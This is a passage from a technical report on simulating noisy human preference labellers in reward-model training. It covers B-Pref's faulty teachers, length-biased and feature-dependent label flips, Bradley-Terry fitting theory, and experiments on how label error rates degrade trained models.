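1. **Skip.** If even the better clip's total reward is below a threshold, the teacher gives no label, like a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
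2. **Tie.** If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, the teacher calls the clips equal. The label is then (0.5, 0.5), which trains the reward model to give them the same score.
3. **Discount early moments.** The teacher recalculates both totals with less weight on the start of the clip. It multiplies each step's reward by a number γ once for every step that comes after it. With γ at 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first step almost none.
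4. **Choose.** The teacher draws its preference from the Bradley-Terry formula, using the discounted totals and a rationality constant β.
5. **Make a mistake.** The teacher reverses the label with probability ε.

The order matters when several faults are switched on at once. Mistakes come last and never affect a skip or a tie, so ε is the flip rate among the remaining labels only. The skip and tie checks use undiscounted totals, so a teacher that gives little weight to the start of a clip when choosing a label still counts every step equally when checking for a skip or a tie. Discounting also shrinks the gap between the two clips' totals. If one clip is ahead by the same amount at every step, a γ of 0.9 cuts the gap over 50 steps to a fifth, which has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by five.

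Lee and colleagues avoided these interactions by testing one fault at a time. They set β to 1 for the teacher with random choices, γ to 0.9 for the short-sighted one and ε to 0.1 for the mistaken one. An appendix gives ε = 0 for the mistaken teacher, evidently a misprint, since that would make it the same as the oracle. They set the skip and tie thresholds to a tenth of the robot's current average reward over a clip of that length, so the thresholds rose as the robot improved. They chose moving thresholds because the scale of the gold reward differs between tasks. But they kept β at 1 on every task, so the random teacher may have made many more errors on one task than on another.

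The benchmark has two locomotion tasks, in which a two-legged or four-legged robot learns to walk, and two manipulation tasks, in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into place. Lee and colleagues ran two learning algorithms ten times under each condition. They scored the walking robots relative to robots trained directly on the gold reward, and the arms by how often they succeeded.

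Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle and with the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties. They often did badly with the mistaken and random teachers, which can give wrong labels. On the four-legged robot, ties and skips worked better than perfect labels. One likely reason is that the oracle picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which pushes the reward model to separate their scores. Ties also did not waste questions on this robot. When the algorithm asked about the pairs for which its reward model was most uncertain, the teacher declared more ties, yet the robot earned more reward.

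B-Pref is now five years old, but robotics researchers still use its simulated teachers. One of them gives less weight to the start of a clip, which suits robots better than written answers. *RIME* (2024), which proposes a filter for wrong labels, uses B-Pref's teachers, and *Residual Reward Models* uses the random and mistaken teachers, with flip rates of 10% and 15%.

The most elaborate reuse is in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which adapted all five faults to simulated users who label single clips good or bad. Each user scores a clip between 0 and 1 and calls it good if the score is above 0.5. The program then applies a randomly chosen fault to each label. The milder of two settings altered 16% of the labels and the harsher one 28%.

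The five faults in the milder setting contribute unequally. One uses β = 1, as B-Pref did, but no clip can score more than 0.5 above or below the cutoff, so even a perfect clip gets a "good" label only σ(0.5), or 62%, of the time. This fault applies to a fifth of the labels and reverses between 38% and 50% of them, so it accounts for roughly 8 to 10 of the 16 percentage points.

### Errors with a direction

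B-Pref's short-sighted teacher differs from its random and mistaken ones because its errors have a direction. It undervalues a strong start every time, so asking it again about the same pair doesn't help. For written answers the obvious candidate for a systematic error is length, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that length sways human preferences. A simulated judge can have the same weakness if the formula includes a term for it:

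P(A beats B) = σ((Δ + b·L) / T)

Here L is A's length minus B's, and b is the gold reward the judge wrongly credits per unit of length. Setting b to 0 gives the ordinary judge.

Suppose a judge has T = 1 and A is better than B by 0.5. B is 100 words longer, and the length bias b is 0.01 per word, so the judge adds 1.0 to B's score. The judge therefore acts as if A were worse by 0.5, and A wins only σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the votes. A thousand votes would split about 378 to 622 in favor of B, the wrong answer. An unbiased judge would give A 62% of the votes, so collecting more votes would help. The majority of 101 votes would be right more than 99% of the time with the unbiased judge and wrong just as often with the biased one.

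Lowering the temperature makes this judge worse on the pair. At T = 0.1, A wins less than 1% of the votes, while at T = 4 it wins 47%. Experimenters studying both faults should vary b and T separately, because a high temperature partly hides the bias.

The error rate also barely reflects the bias. Suppose the better answer in another pair is also the longer one, with the same gap and the same difference in length. The bias now helps, and the better answer wins σ(1.5), or 82%, of the votes. Over equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, the biased judge has an error rate of 40%, against 38% without the bias, but it picks the longer answer 72% of the time instead of 50%. A paper that uses a biased judge should report how often the judge picks the longer answer as well as its error rate.

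The experimenter can also choose b to match how often people favor the longer answer. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, people preferred the longer output 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. The summary judge from Gao, Alon and Metzler's calibration errs 25% of the time, with T at 1.25 and gaps whose standard deviation is about 2.1. For this judge, if length and quality are unrelated, a flat bonus b of roughly 0.9 makes the longer answer win 62% of the time. By the same normal approximation as before, this raises the error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. But longer answers may sometimes win because they are better, so the experimenter should first measure how often the judge picks the longer answer with b at 0, and then use b only to make up the difference.

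A judge can also have an accidental length bias. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes a synthetic annotator that prefers the text with the higher probability under a language model. Each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1, so long texts score poorly. The annotator chose short sequences over long ones about 97% of the time, even though the distribution representing its preferences consisted of long texts. Later experiments in the paper correct for length.

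### Flips tied to a feature

A more flexible design leaves the judge's reward unchanged and lets the flip rate vary between pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) replaces the constant ε with a function N of the two clips, so that P′ = N + (1 − 2N)P. Uniform flips are the case where N is the same for every pair.

Such flips don't necessarily favor one kind of answer. To simulate annotators who skim long prompts, an experimenter might flip 5% of labels on short prompts and 30% on long ones. The judge is then less reliable on long prompts, but a majority of repeated votes still finds the better answer. If the experimenter instead flips only labels that favor the shorter answer, the errors all favor the longer one. Unlike the length term in the formula, this rule is as likely to flip the label when the short answer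 is far better as when it is slightly better.

Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which labels to flip on pairs of robot clips. In the first, they flipped labels where the clips differed greatly in torque, the twisting force at the robot's joints, on the theory that jerky movement is hard to judge. In the second, they flipped labels on pairs of similar clips. In the third, they flipped labels on pairs whose clips got the closest scores from the reward model as trained so far. The table shows the average gold reward of the trained robots when 30% of labels were wrong.

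| Labels flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Large difference in torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Close scores from the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three targeted designs did less damage than uniform flips on Walker but more on the other two robots. The scores are averages of five runs, with standard deviations from about 70 to 230, so only the largest differences mean much. They also partly reflect which errors *RIME*'s filter catches, since the learner included it. Still, the flip rate alone clearly doesn't determine the outcome. On HalfCheetah, flipping 30% of the labels led to a score of 473 under one design and 182 under another.

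Flipping the pairs with close scores has a different effect from raising the temperature. A high temperature affects pairs that are close in gold reward, and at worst it gives their labels a 50% chance of being wrong. Li and colleagues' rule affects pairs that the reward model currently scores about equally, even if their gold rewards are far apart, and it makes all of their labels wrong. The set of affected pairs also changes as the model learns.

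Two of the paper's formulas are worth checking before reuse. One suggested rule for similar clips sets the flip probability N to 1 divided by the squared distance between them, with a maximum of 1. A judge with this rule always picks the worse of two nearly identical clips. A person who can't tell them apart would guess, so a maximum of 0.5 is more realistic. The printed formula for torque gives a flip probability that depends on which clip comes first. Swapping the clips turns 70% into 30%, but Li and colleagues' definition requires the same probability in either order.

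Li and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as the judge, which makes its own errors without any flip rule. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest model mislabelled 46% of the pairs, mostly ones with similar images. Training on its labels reached a score of −201, against −2,237 with the same share of uniform flips (scores closer to zero are better). With a larger model that mislabelled only 7% of pairs, training on the model's labels did worse than uniform flips, scoring −158 against −22. However, they ran the larger models only once.

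### Flips on clear-cut pairs

An experimenter can also flip only labels with a large gold gap, whereas a high temperature flips labels most often when the gap is small. This imitates someone who reads the rating scale backwards but commits to an answer only when the difference is clear, or a saboteur who targets the most informative labels. It is a good stress test because each wrong label contradicts the gold reward by a large margin.

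The next table compares four judges, each with a 10% error rate. It gives the average gap on the pairs each judge mislabels, in standard deviations of the gap, assuming that gaps are normally distributed. The figures are this report's own calculations.

| How the 10% of errors arise | Average gap on mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|
| Flipping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps | 0.06 |
| Temperature | 0.20 |
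| Uniform flips | 0.80 |
| Flipping the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps | 2.06 |

At the same error rate, the average mislabelled pair has a gold-reward gap four times as wide under uniform flips as under a high temperature, and flipping the clearest pairs widens it by another factor of 2.5. Two papers that both report "10% noise" may therefore have tested very different judges. The average gap is only a rough guide to harm, as the HalfCheetah result shows, because a reward model may depend heavily on a few labels that resolve its uncertainty. It is still worth reporting next to the error rate because it is easy to calculate from the gold rewards.

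### Errors fixed per answer

The standard judge draws new errors for every comparison. The alternative judge draws one error for each answer, stores it, and adds it to the answer's gold reward in every comparison that includes that answer. This imitates a reader who is fooled by a fluent mistake in an answer, regardless of which answer it is compared with.

Suppose A, B and C have gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the stored errors are 0 for A and B and 1.5 for C. The judge values C at 1.5, so C always beats B and loses to A. The judge behaves exactly like an accurate judge with a slightly different gold reward. Asking it again about B and C gives the same wrong label, so only a second judge with its own stored errors can help correct it.

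This design makes a difference only when answers appear more than once. If the stored errors follow the Gumbel distribution with scale T, and each answer appears in a single pair with a single label, the labels have exactly the same distribution as those of a Bradley-Terry judge at temperature T. If the experimenter instead compares all eight answers to a prompt with one another, each answer appears in seven pairs, and one badly overrated answer can make up to seven labels wrong. The 28 labels then carry less information than 28 labels with independent errors would.

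### Shifted grades

For some datasets, annotators grade how much better one answer is than the other, so their errors can be smaller than a full reversal. HelpSteer2, for example, uses seven grades, from −3 for "significantly worse" to +3 for "significantly better". An experimenter can simulate such a judge by adding random error to the reward gap and using fixed thresholds to convert the result into a grade.

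Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, added errors to the human grades in HelpSteer2, on top of any mistakes the annotators had already made. They used two methods: moving a grade up or down one level with equal probability, or replacing it with any of the seven grades at random. They then trained a reward model on the corrupted grades and measured the share of test pairs it ranked correctly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark.

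| Share of grades corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 84% |
| 25% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 75% | 81% | 72% |
| 100% | 85% | 53% |

Moving every grade by one level did no measurable harm, but this is weak evidence of robustness to wrong labels, because the shift never reverses a winner. A grade of +1 becomes either 0 or +2, and the cap at +3 leaves half of the top grades unchanged. Random replacement is harsher, but fewer than half of the replacements reverse a winner. Three of the seven grades favor the other answer, so replacing 25% of the grades reverses the winner in about 11% of pairs that had one.

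Afsharrad and colleagues' formula for the one-level shift simulates an annotator who overstates and understates preferences at random, though they call the shift systematic and describe an annotator who consistently does one or the other. A consistent overstater would move every grade away from zero, which still wouldn't change the winner. To give a graded judge a real bias, the experimenter has to fix the direction of the shift, for example by moving every grade one level towards the longer answer. Ties then become narrow wins for the longer answer, and its narrow losses become ties. A two-level shift turns those narrow losses into wins.

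## What a reward model can recover from the judge's labels

A proxy reward model trains only on the judge's labels, so how much of the gold reward it can recover depends on how the judge makes mistakes. Suppose first that the judge labels every pair a huge number of times, so that sampling noise is negligible. The question is then which scores minimize the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Temperature keeps the gaps in proportion

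If the judge prefers A with probability P and the fitted model predicts p, the expected loss per label is −P log p − (1 − P) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals P. A judge at temperature T has P = σ(Δ/T), so the best fitted gap is Δ/T. The model is correctly specified, meaning that some set of scores reproduces the judge's choice probabilities exactly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove this result at T = 1 for reward functions of any form by splitting the expected loss into a part that the scores can't change and a part that measures the mismatch between predicted and true probabilities.

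Suppose answers A, B and C have gold rewards of 6, 4 and 0. At T = 2, their fitted scores are 3, 2 and 0, plus any constant. The fit preserves the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps, so B still leads C by twice as much as A leads B. It loses only the scale of the gaps, because the labels can't separate reward scale from temperature.

The unknown scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the experimenter only ranks answers, but it does matter in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under that penalty, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward / penalty weight), so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight. An experimenter who compares judges at several temperatures with one penalty weight is therefore changing the effective strength of the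 penalty as well as the noise in the labels. Rescaling each proxy's scores to the same standard deviation on a fixed set of answers removes most of this problem.

With a finite number of labels, the fit is least accurate on wide gaps. Sun and colleagues show that the error in the fitted gap is roughly the error in the predicted probability divided by P(1 − P). If the prediction is one percentage point off on an even pair, the fitted gap is off by 0.04. If the true gap is 4, at T = 1, a prediction one point too high gives a fitted gap of 4.82, and one point too low gives 3.55. They therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

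A length-biased judge also fits the Bradley-Terry formula. But if the network can represent length, the reward model then recovers (gold reward + b × length)/T, where b is the judge's bonus per unit of length.

### Flips squeeze the wide gaps

Uniform flips break the formula because they cap how often the better answer can win. The Bradley-Terry fit has no term for flips, so it converts the win rate P′ into a gap by taking the log-odds, log(P′/(1 − P′)). At a flip rate of 0.1, the cap is 90%, which corresponds to log-odds of log 9, or 2.20. The fit therefore cannot recover a wider gap from labels on a single pair. The table compares a judge at T = 1 with 10% flips and a judge at T = 2 without flips.

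| Gold gap | Log-odds, T = 1 and 10% flips | Log-odds, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 5.00 |

The higher temperature halves every reward gap that the model recovers. Flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the smallest gaps by about 20% and a gap of 10 by 78%, so the widest gaps become very hard to tell apart. At T = 1, distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 10 by two standard errors takes about 600 labels without flips and about 13,000 with them. A loss function that includes the flip rate can correct this shrinkage.

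The squeezed gaps are also inconsistent with each other. Suppose A, B and C have gold rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The labels imply a gap of 1.42 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. These add up to 2.83 before rounding, but the labels on A and C imply a gap of only 2.05, so no set of scores can match all three. If the judge labels the three pairs equally often, the best fit is 1.21 for each of the small gaps and 2.43 for the large one. The model then predicts that A beats C 92% of the time, compared with 89% in the labels, and that B beats C 77% of the time, compared with 80%. The fitted gap of 2.43 can exceed the 2.20 ceiling because the ceiling applies to each pair's labels separately.

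The fit preserves the order in that example, but flips can change it even with unlimited labels, depending on which pairs the judge sees. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have gold rewards of 5, 4, 0 and 2, and the judge compares A with C, B with D, and D with C. The fit puts A 2.14 above C, B 1.42 above D, and D 1.42 above C. B therefore ends up 2.83 above C and ranks ahead of A, the better answer. Without flips, the same three comparisons recover all four rewards at T = 1. Comparing every answer with every other equally often prevents this kind of reversal, but preference datasets rarely do that.

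### Perfect labels leave the scale undefined

A perfectly accurate judge's labels give the order of every pair but no information about the size of any gap. If A always beats B, the Bradley-Terry loss on the pair is 0.31 at a fitted gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. A wider gap always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum and the best estimate of the gap is infinite.

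Finite estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other, a condition that *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) traces to a 1957 paper by Ford. A perfect judge's labels always violate this condition, because the best answer never loses and so no chain leads to it. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a graph-based procedure for analyzing comparison data when some estimates don't exist.

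The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a preference for moderate scores to the loss. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives an intuitive version, equivalent to adding two invented games for each player, one won and one lost. If the invented games are against an opponent with a score fixed at 0, and A has beaten B five times out of five, the fitted gap is 2.20, which gives A a 90% chance of winning. With fifty wins out of fifty, the gap is 4.15. When A wins every time, the fitted gap depends on the number of labels and the strength of the regularization, and is the same whether the gold gap is 0.1 or 10.

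The ranking is much less sensitive to such choices. In *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, Yan (2014) perturbs the results slightly to restore finite estimates, and finds in numerical studies that the ranking hardly depends on the size of the perturbation.

Training length plays a similar role in a neural network. The gradient that widens a gap is proportional to the predicted chance that the wrong answer wins, which is 27% at a fitted gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. So the scores keep spreading, more and more slowly, until the experimenter stops training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) calls this drift towards predicted probabilities of 1 a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and proposes a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. Its term for the drift, "over-optimization",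 usually means a falling gold reward elsewhere. DPO uses the same loss, and Sun and colleagues cite an earlier warning that it can overfit when preferences are deterministic.

The loss can also lack a finite minimum when the judge is noisy. This happens if each pair has one stored label and the network is flexible enough to match every label, including the wrong ones. Even with ten labels on a pair with a gap of 2, all ten will agree 28% of the time at T = 1. Temperature noise yields Δ/T when many labels constrain each score, either directly or through features that the answers share.

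### The right amount of noise for measuring a gap

If a judge sometimes errs, a reward model can estimate the reward gap between two responses from how often the better one wins. At T = 1, a win rate of 88% implies a gap of 2, and a win rate of 73% implies a gap of 1. With a judge that never errs, the win rate would be 100% for both gaps.

Fisher information measures how much one label, on average, narrows down an unknown quantity. With n labels, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n × information). For the ratio Δ/T, the information per label is P(1 − P), which is also the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss. If T is known, dividing by T² gives the information per label about Δ, which is P(1 − P)/T². The table applies this to a gap of 2 and also shows the chance that a majority vote of five labels picks the better answer.

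| Temperature | Single label correct | Information about the gap | Majority of five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.005 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.071 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 88% | 0.105 | 98.6% |
| 2 | 73% | 0.049 | 87.6% |
| 4 | 62% | 0.015 | 72.1% |

For a pair with a gap of Δ = 2, one hundred labels estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.31 at T = 1 and 0.45 at T = 2. At T = 0.25, all hundred labels have a 97% chance of agreeing, which would make the estimate infinite. The labels are most informative when the gap is 2.4 times the temperature, where the judge gets the pair right 92% of the time. The best temperature is therefore 0.83 for a gap of 2 and 0.21 for a gap of 0.5, so no single temperature is best for every pair in a dataset that contains both. The same ratio minimizes the percentage error in Δ/T, so it also applies to someone who doesn't know T and only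 wants the relative sizes of the gaps.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found a related effect with demonstrations instead of comparisons. They simulated people acting in 20 small random environments and calculated how well an observer could infer which of 64 reward functions each person had. Given enough data, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they analyzed had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behavior did. Random errors with a rationality constant of 10 (a temperature of 0.1) were among the best three. Irrationality can help because people with different rewards may act identically when they are rational but differently when they are not. This advantage depends on the observer modeling the errors correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, the inference could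 be worse than ignoring the behavior.

### When only the order matters

The last column of the table has no peak. If the goal is to learn which answer is better, lowering the temperature always helps, and the perfect judge is best. An experiment may need the sizes of the gaps or just the order of the answers, depending on how it uses the reward model.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order for best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Distorting the scores doesn't change the pick if their order stays the same. They therefore also tried a classifier that predicts whether an answer won its comparison, without using the other answer as input, and used its log-odds as the score. In best-of-500 tests with simulated judges whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry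 models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors increased.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average reward over many answers, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose one language model's answers always have a gold reward of 2, while another's have a reward of 0 half the time and 5 the other half, for a higher average of 2.5. If a reward model learns its scores from comparisons with an answer whose gold reward is 0, labeled by a T = 1 judge with 10% flips, it scores the first model's answers at 1.42 and the second's at 0 or 2.14, for an average of 1.07. Training would then favor the first model, which has the lower average gold reward, even though the reward model puts the answers in the right order. Temperature noise alone can't cause this reversal in the large-sample limit, because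 dividing all rewards by T divides both averages by T.

### How many labels the fit needs

Zhu and colleagues prove how quickly a Bradley-Terry fit approaches the gold reward as labels accumulate. They assume that the gold reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model these could be the outputs of the last layer but one, with only the final layer left to train. They also assume that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry formula at T = 1, that its labels are independent, and that features and weights stay within known limits. If the comparisons cover every direction in which the features can vary, then with probability at least 1 − δ

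error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of labels and C is an unspecified constant. The error is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps on the pairs the judge labeled. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound, and doubling the number of features requires up to twice as many labels.

The factor γ is the smallest possible value of P(1 − P), which occurs at the widest gap allowed. (The printed lemma computes γ from half the widest gap, but the proof uses the full gap, and the proof's version is the one to calculate with.) If no gap can exceed 2, γ is 0.105. If gaps can reach 10, γ is 0.000045, and keeping the same bound takes about five million times as many labels. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real fit will normally do far better. But like the information calculation, it shows that labels on very wide gaps provide little information about the size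 of those gaps.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to a whole neural network. When the reward is not a weighted sum of fixed features, the bound gains a term that does not shrink as the judge provides more labels. The guarantee also doesn't cover flipped labels, because a judge whose labels are sometimes flipped no longer follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

A small error on the labeled pairs also doesn't guarantee good choices elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers whose gold rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. The judge compares the first two n − 1 times and the second with the third once. That single comparison comes out wrong about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward model tends to treat the feature shared by the first two answers as good when it is bad. A system that picks the highest score then takes one of the two worst answers, so the average loss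 stays above 0.1 no matter how many labels the first pair gets. They propose pessimism, which scores each answer at the low end of its plausible range, so answers with little evidence get lower scores. With pessimism, the loss in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a simulation with 10 to 500 labels was consistent with this.

### When the judge compares something else

This assumes that the judge compares the quantity the model is supposed to learn. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a fit can go when the judge compares a different quantity, even truthfully. A language world model reads a description of an action and assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Here, the action was a simulated robot arm pushing a cube past an object that it should not touch,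 with 12 possible outcomes. The researchers enumerated 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error for each push, so they knew the true probabilities exactly.

Shi and colleagues began with a model that was already accurate and trained it further on comparisons. For each comparison, the simulation drew an actual outcome, and the judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The training loss applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the model's own probabilities, giving −log(p/(p + q)), where p is the winner's probability and q is the loser's. Before this training, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. Afterwards, it put 39% there in one run and 43% in another. The figure ranged from 27% to 43% across all the variants they tried.

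A candidate wins a comparison by being closer to what happened, so a candidate that never happens can still win. Suppose a cube stops on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and never in the middle. "Middle" beats "left" when the cube stops on the right and beats "right" when it stops on the left, so it wins half of its comparisons against each. "Left" and "right" also split their comparisons evenly. All three have the same win rate, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives each a probability of one third, including "middle".

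More comparisons don't fix this, because the fit converges on the wrong target. Shi and colleagues calculated that target before training, and it assigns an average of 37.9% of the probability to outcomes that never occur. The trained models assigned those outcomes 33% with 16 comparisons per push, and between 38% and 43% with 64 to 1,024.

A likelihood that includes the judge's rule avoids the problem because it gives each label the total probability of all the outcomes that would have produced it. In the cube example, "left" beats "middle" only when the cube stops on the left, so a 50% win rate means a 50% chance of stopping on the left. The same is true for the right, which leaves no probability for the middle. When the world model in the main experiment was trained this way on the same comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model, its misplaced probability stayed at 0.5% to 0.6%.

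The effect on the robot's decisions varied. The robot was to reject a push if the predicted chance of a drop or a collision exceeded a threshold chosen for the original model. After Bradley-Terry training, the robot wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold recovered the loss, but that required the true probabilities. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible, and all four counted as hazards. Without them, the Bradley-Terry model still put about 29 percentage points more probability on outcomes that never occurred than the rule-aware version did, but the robot's decisions worsened by less than one point on average.

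The experiment used one task, one small language model and one judge. A finer grid of 252 combinations lowered the misplaced probability to between 34% and 37%. The calculated target doesn't depend on the model, so the distortion should appear wherever a judge rewards closeness and the experimenter reads the scores as probabilities. The remedy is less certain to transfer, because Shi and colleagues gave their likelihood the judge's exact rule. They did not test a likelihood that has to estimate the rule, which anyone working with human labels would need.

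## Measuring the damage as the judge gets worse

Errors in a reward model matter because a language model or a robot trains on its scores. Researchers measure the harm by training the same system several times, each time on labels from a less reliable judge, and scoring every result with the gold reward.

### Running the experiment

The steps are much the same for language models and robots:

1. Fix the gold reward and set aside test prompts. Neither should change once training starts.
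2. Sample pairs of answers and store the gold reward of each answer.
3. Label the same pairs at every error rate under study.
4. Count the labels that contradict the gold order. The results should report this realized error rate next to the target.
5. Train one system on each set of labels, with the same starting weights, data order and settings.
6. Have each system answer the test prompts, and score its answers with the gold reward.

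The choice of pairs in step 2 can matter as much as the judge. Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked answers, the reward models often failed to improve the gold reward. Pairing the best answer with the worst avoided the problem. Changing the pairs also changes the error rate, so the judge needs recalibrating.

In step 5, the experimenter shouldn't use the gold reward to pick a learning rate or a stopping point, because a developer with human labels couldn't. Aouad and colleagues used the loss on 512 held-out comparisons to pick their learning rate.

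Step 6 needs many test prompts. A win rate of 70% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, and the training seed adds further variation. With only one run per error rate, two nearby error rates can easily end up in the wrong order.

### Controls

The first control is the error-free baseline, trained on clean labels for the same pairs.

At the other end of the scale, the labels are coin tosses. Training on them usually makes the model worse, because DPO moves the model towards whichever answer is labelled "preferred", even if the label is meaningless, and a random move away from a good starting point usually does harm. Gao, Alon and Metzler found that models trained on completely random labels lost to the starting model more often than they beat it. So if training on a noisy judge's labels leaves the model no better or worse than it started, those labels still contained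 some useful information.

The third control is a smaller clean dataset, which tests whether a wrong label is worse than a missing one. Suppose a judge mislabels 25% of 10,000 pairs. The experimenter draws 7,500 of the pairs at random, labels them perfectly and trains on those alone. If the noisy 10,000 do worse than the clean 7,500, the 2,500 wrong labels did more harm than leaving out 2,500 random pairs. The draw is random because, with temperature noise, deleting just the mislabelled pairs would remove mostly close ones and leave pairs with unusually wide gaps.

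Running several sizes of clean dataset also lets the experimenter measure the damage in labels. Reporting that 10,000 noisy labels were as useful as, say, 4,000 clean ones is easier to act on than reporting a drop in gold reward. Christiano and colleagues described human feedback this way when they compared it with 40% fewer synthetic labels.

### Damage grows faster at high error rates

In 2024, Gao, Alon and Metzler ran this experiment on the summary and dialogue tasks whose temperatures they had calibrated. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on example summaries for one task and on the preferred replies in a dialogue dataset for the other. They then had the 11-billion-parameter gold model judge pairs of answers from each fine-tuned model, and used DPO to train the fine-tuned models on the resulting labels. The models are tiny by today's standards,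 so the exact percentages are mainly of historical interest.

The experiments compared three kinds of error at matched rates: temperature noise, normally distributed errors in the rewards, and uniform flips. The outcome measure was the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer had a higher gold reward than the starting model's. Each condition ran 5 to 10 times with different seeds.

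Raising the judge's error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at a 45% error rate, where the win rate stayed above 50%.

One likely reason for the steepening is that wrong labels cancel right ones. With 100 labels, a 10% error rate leaves a surplus of 80 right labels, and a 20% error rate leaves 60, a quarter fewer. Going from 40% to 50% errors removes the entire remaining surplus of 20. Random variation also grows relative to the surplus, which is about 7.5 times its standard deviation at 20% errors but only about twice at 40%.

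The same arithmetic makes the result at 45% less surprising. If 100,000 labels all answer the same question and 45% are wrong, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones by 10,000, more than 30 times the standard deviation of that difference. Real labels are spread over many questions, so a model benefits less, but a large dataset can still contain a usable signal when nearly half its labels are wrong.

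Part of the steepening may come from using win rate as the measure. Suppose both models' gold rewards are normally distributed with the same spread. If the trained model's average falls from 2 standard deviations above the starting model's to 1.5, its win rate drops by less than 7 points, from 92% to 86%. An equal fall from 0.5 to 0 lowers the win rate by 14 points, from 64% to 50%. If a paper also reports the average gain in gold reward, readers can separate this effect from a faster decline in the reward.

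The steep part of the curve matters in practice. Gao, Alon and Metzler put the error rate in real preference data at 20% to 40%. On their curve, reducing errors from 45% to 35% helps a developer far more than reducing them from 20% to 10%.

### Whether the kind of error mattered

At the same error rate, the three kinds of error did not produce significantly different results, and Gao, Alon and Metzler concluded that the rate determines the outcome. Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion, because temperature noise and normal errors give almost identical choice probabilities once their error rates match. The experiment in effect compared only two kinds of judge, and both make errors that favor neither answer on average. It did not test a judge with a bias toward long answers, and later work has found cases in which the type of error matters a great deal.

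They also tested whether stronger regularization would protect the model. They raised the DPO penalty for drifting from the starting model and, separately, the dropout rate, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random. A stronger penalty generally didn't help and sometimes hurt, while higher dropout did significant harm.

### Filtering by the gold gap

Removing some pairs worked better, but only for some kinds of error. Gao, Alon and Metzler calculated a confidence for each pair by putting the gold gap into the plain Bradley-Terry formula. They trained only on pairs above a threshold and did not replace the ones they removed. The filter used the size of the gap and ignored whether the label agreed with it. If it had taken the label into account, even the lowest threshold, 50%, would have removed every wrong label.

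Filtering at a threshold of about 80% improved the win rate for temperature noise and normal errors at every error rate tested, although it discarded more than half the pairs. It didn't help with uniform flips.

A rough calculation for the summary task shows why. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of log 4, or 1.39. If the gaps are normal with a standard deviation of 2.1, as the calibration table implies, about half the pairs have a gap wider than 1.39. The table below shows the results for 100 pairs labeled by a judge with a 25% error rate.

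| Type of error | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 44 | 7 | 13% |
| Uniform flips | 38 | 13 | 25% |

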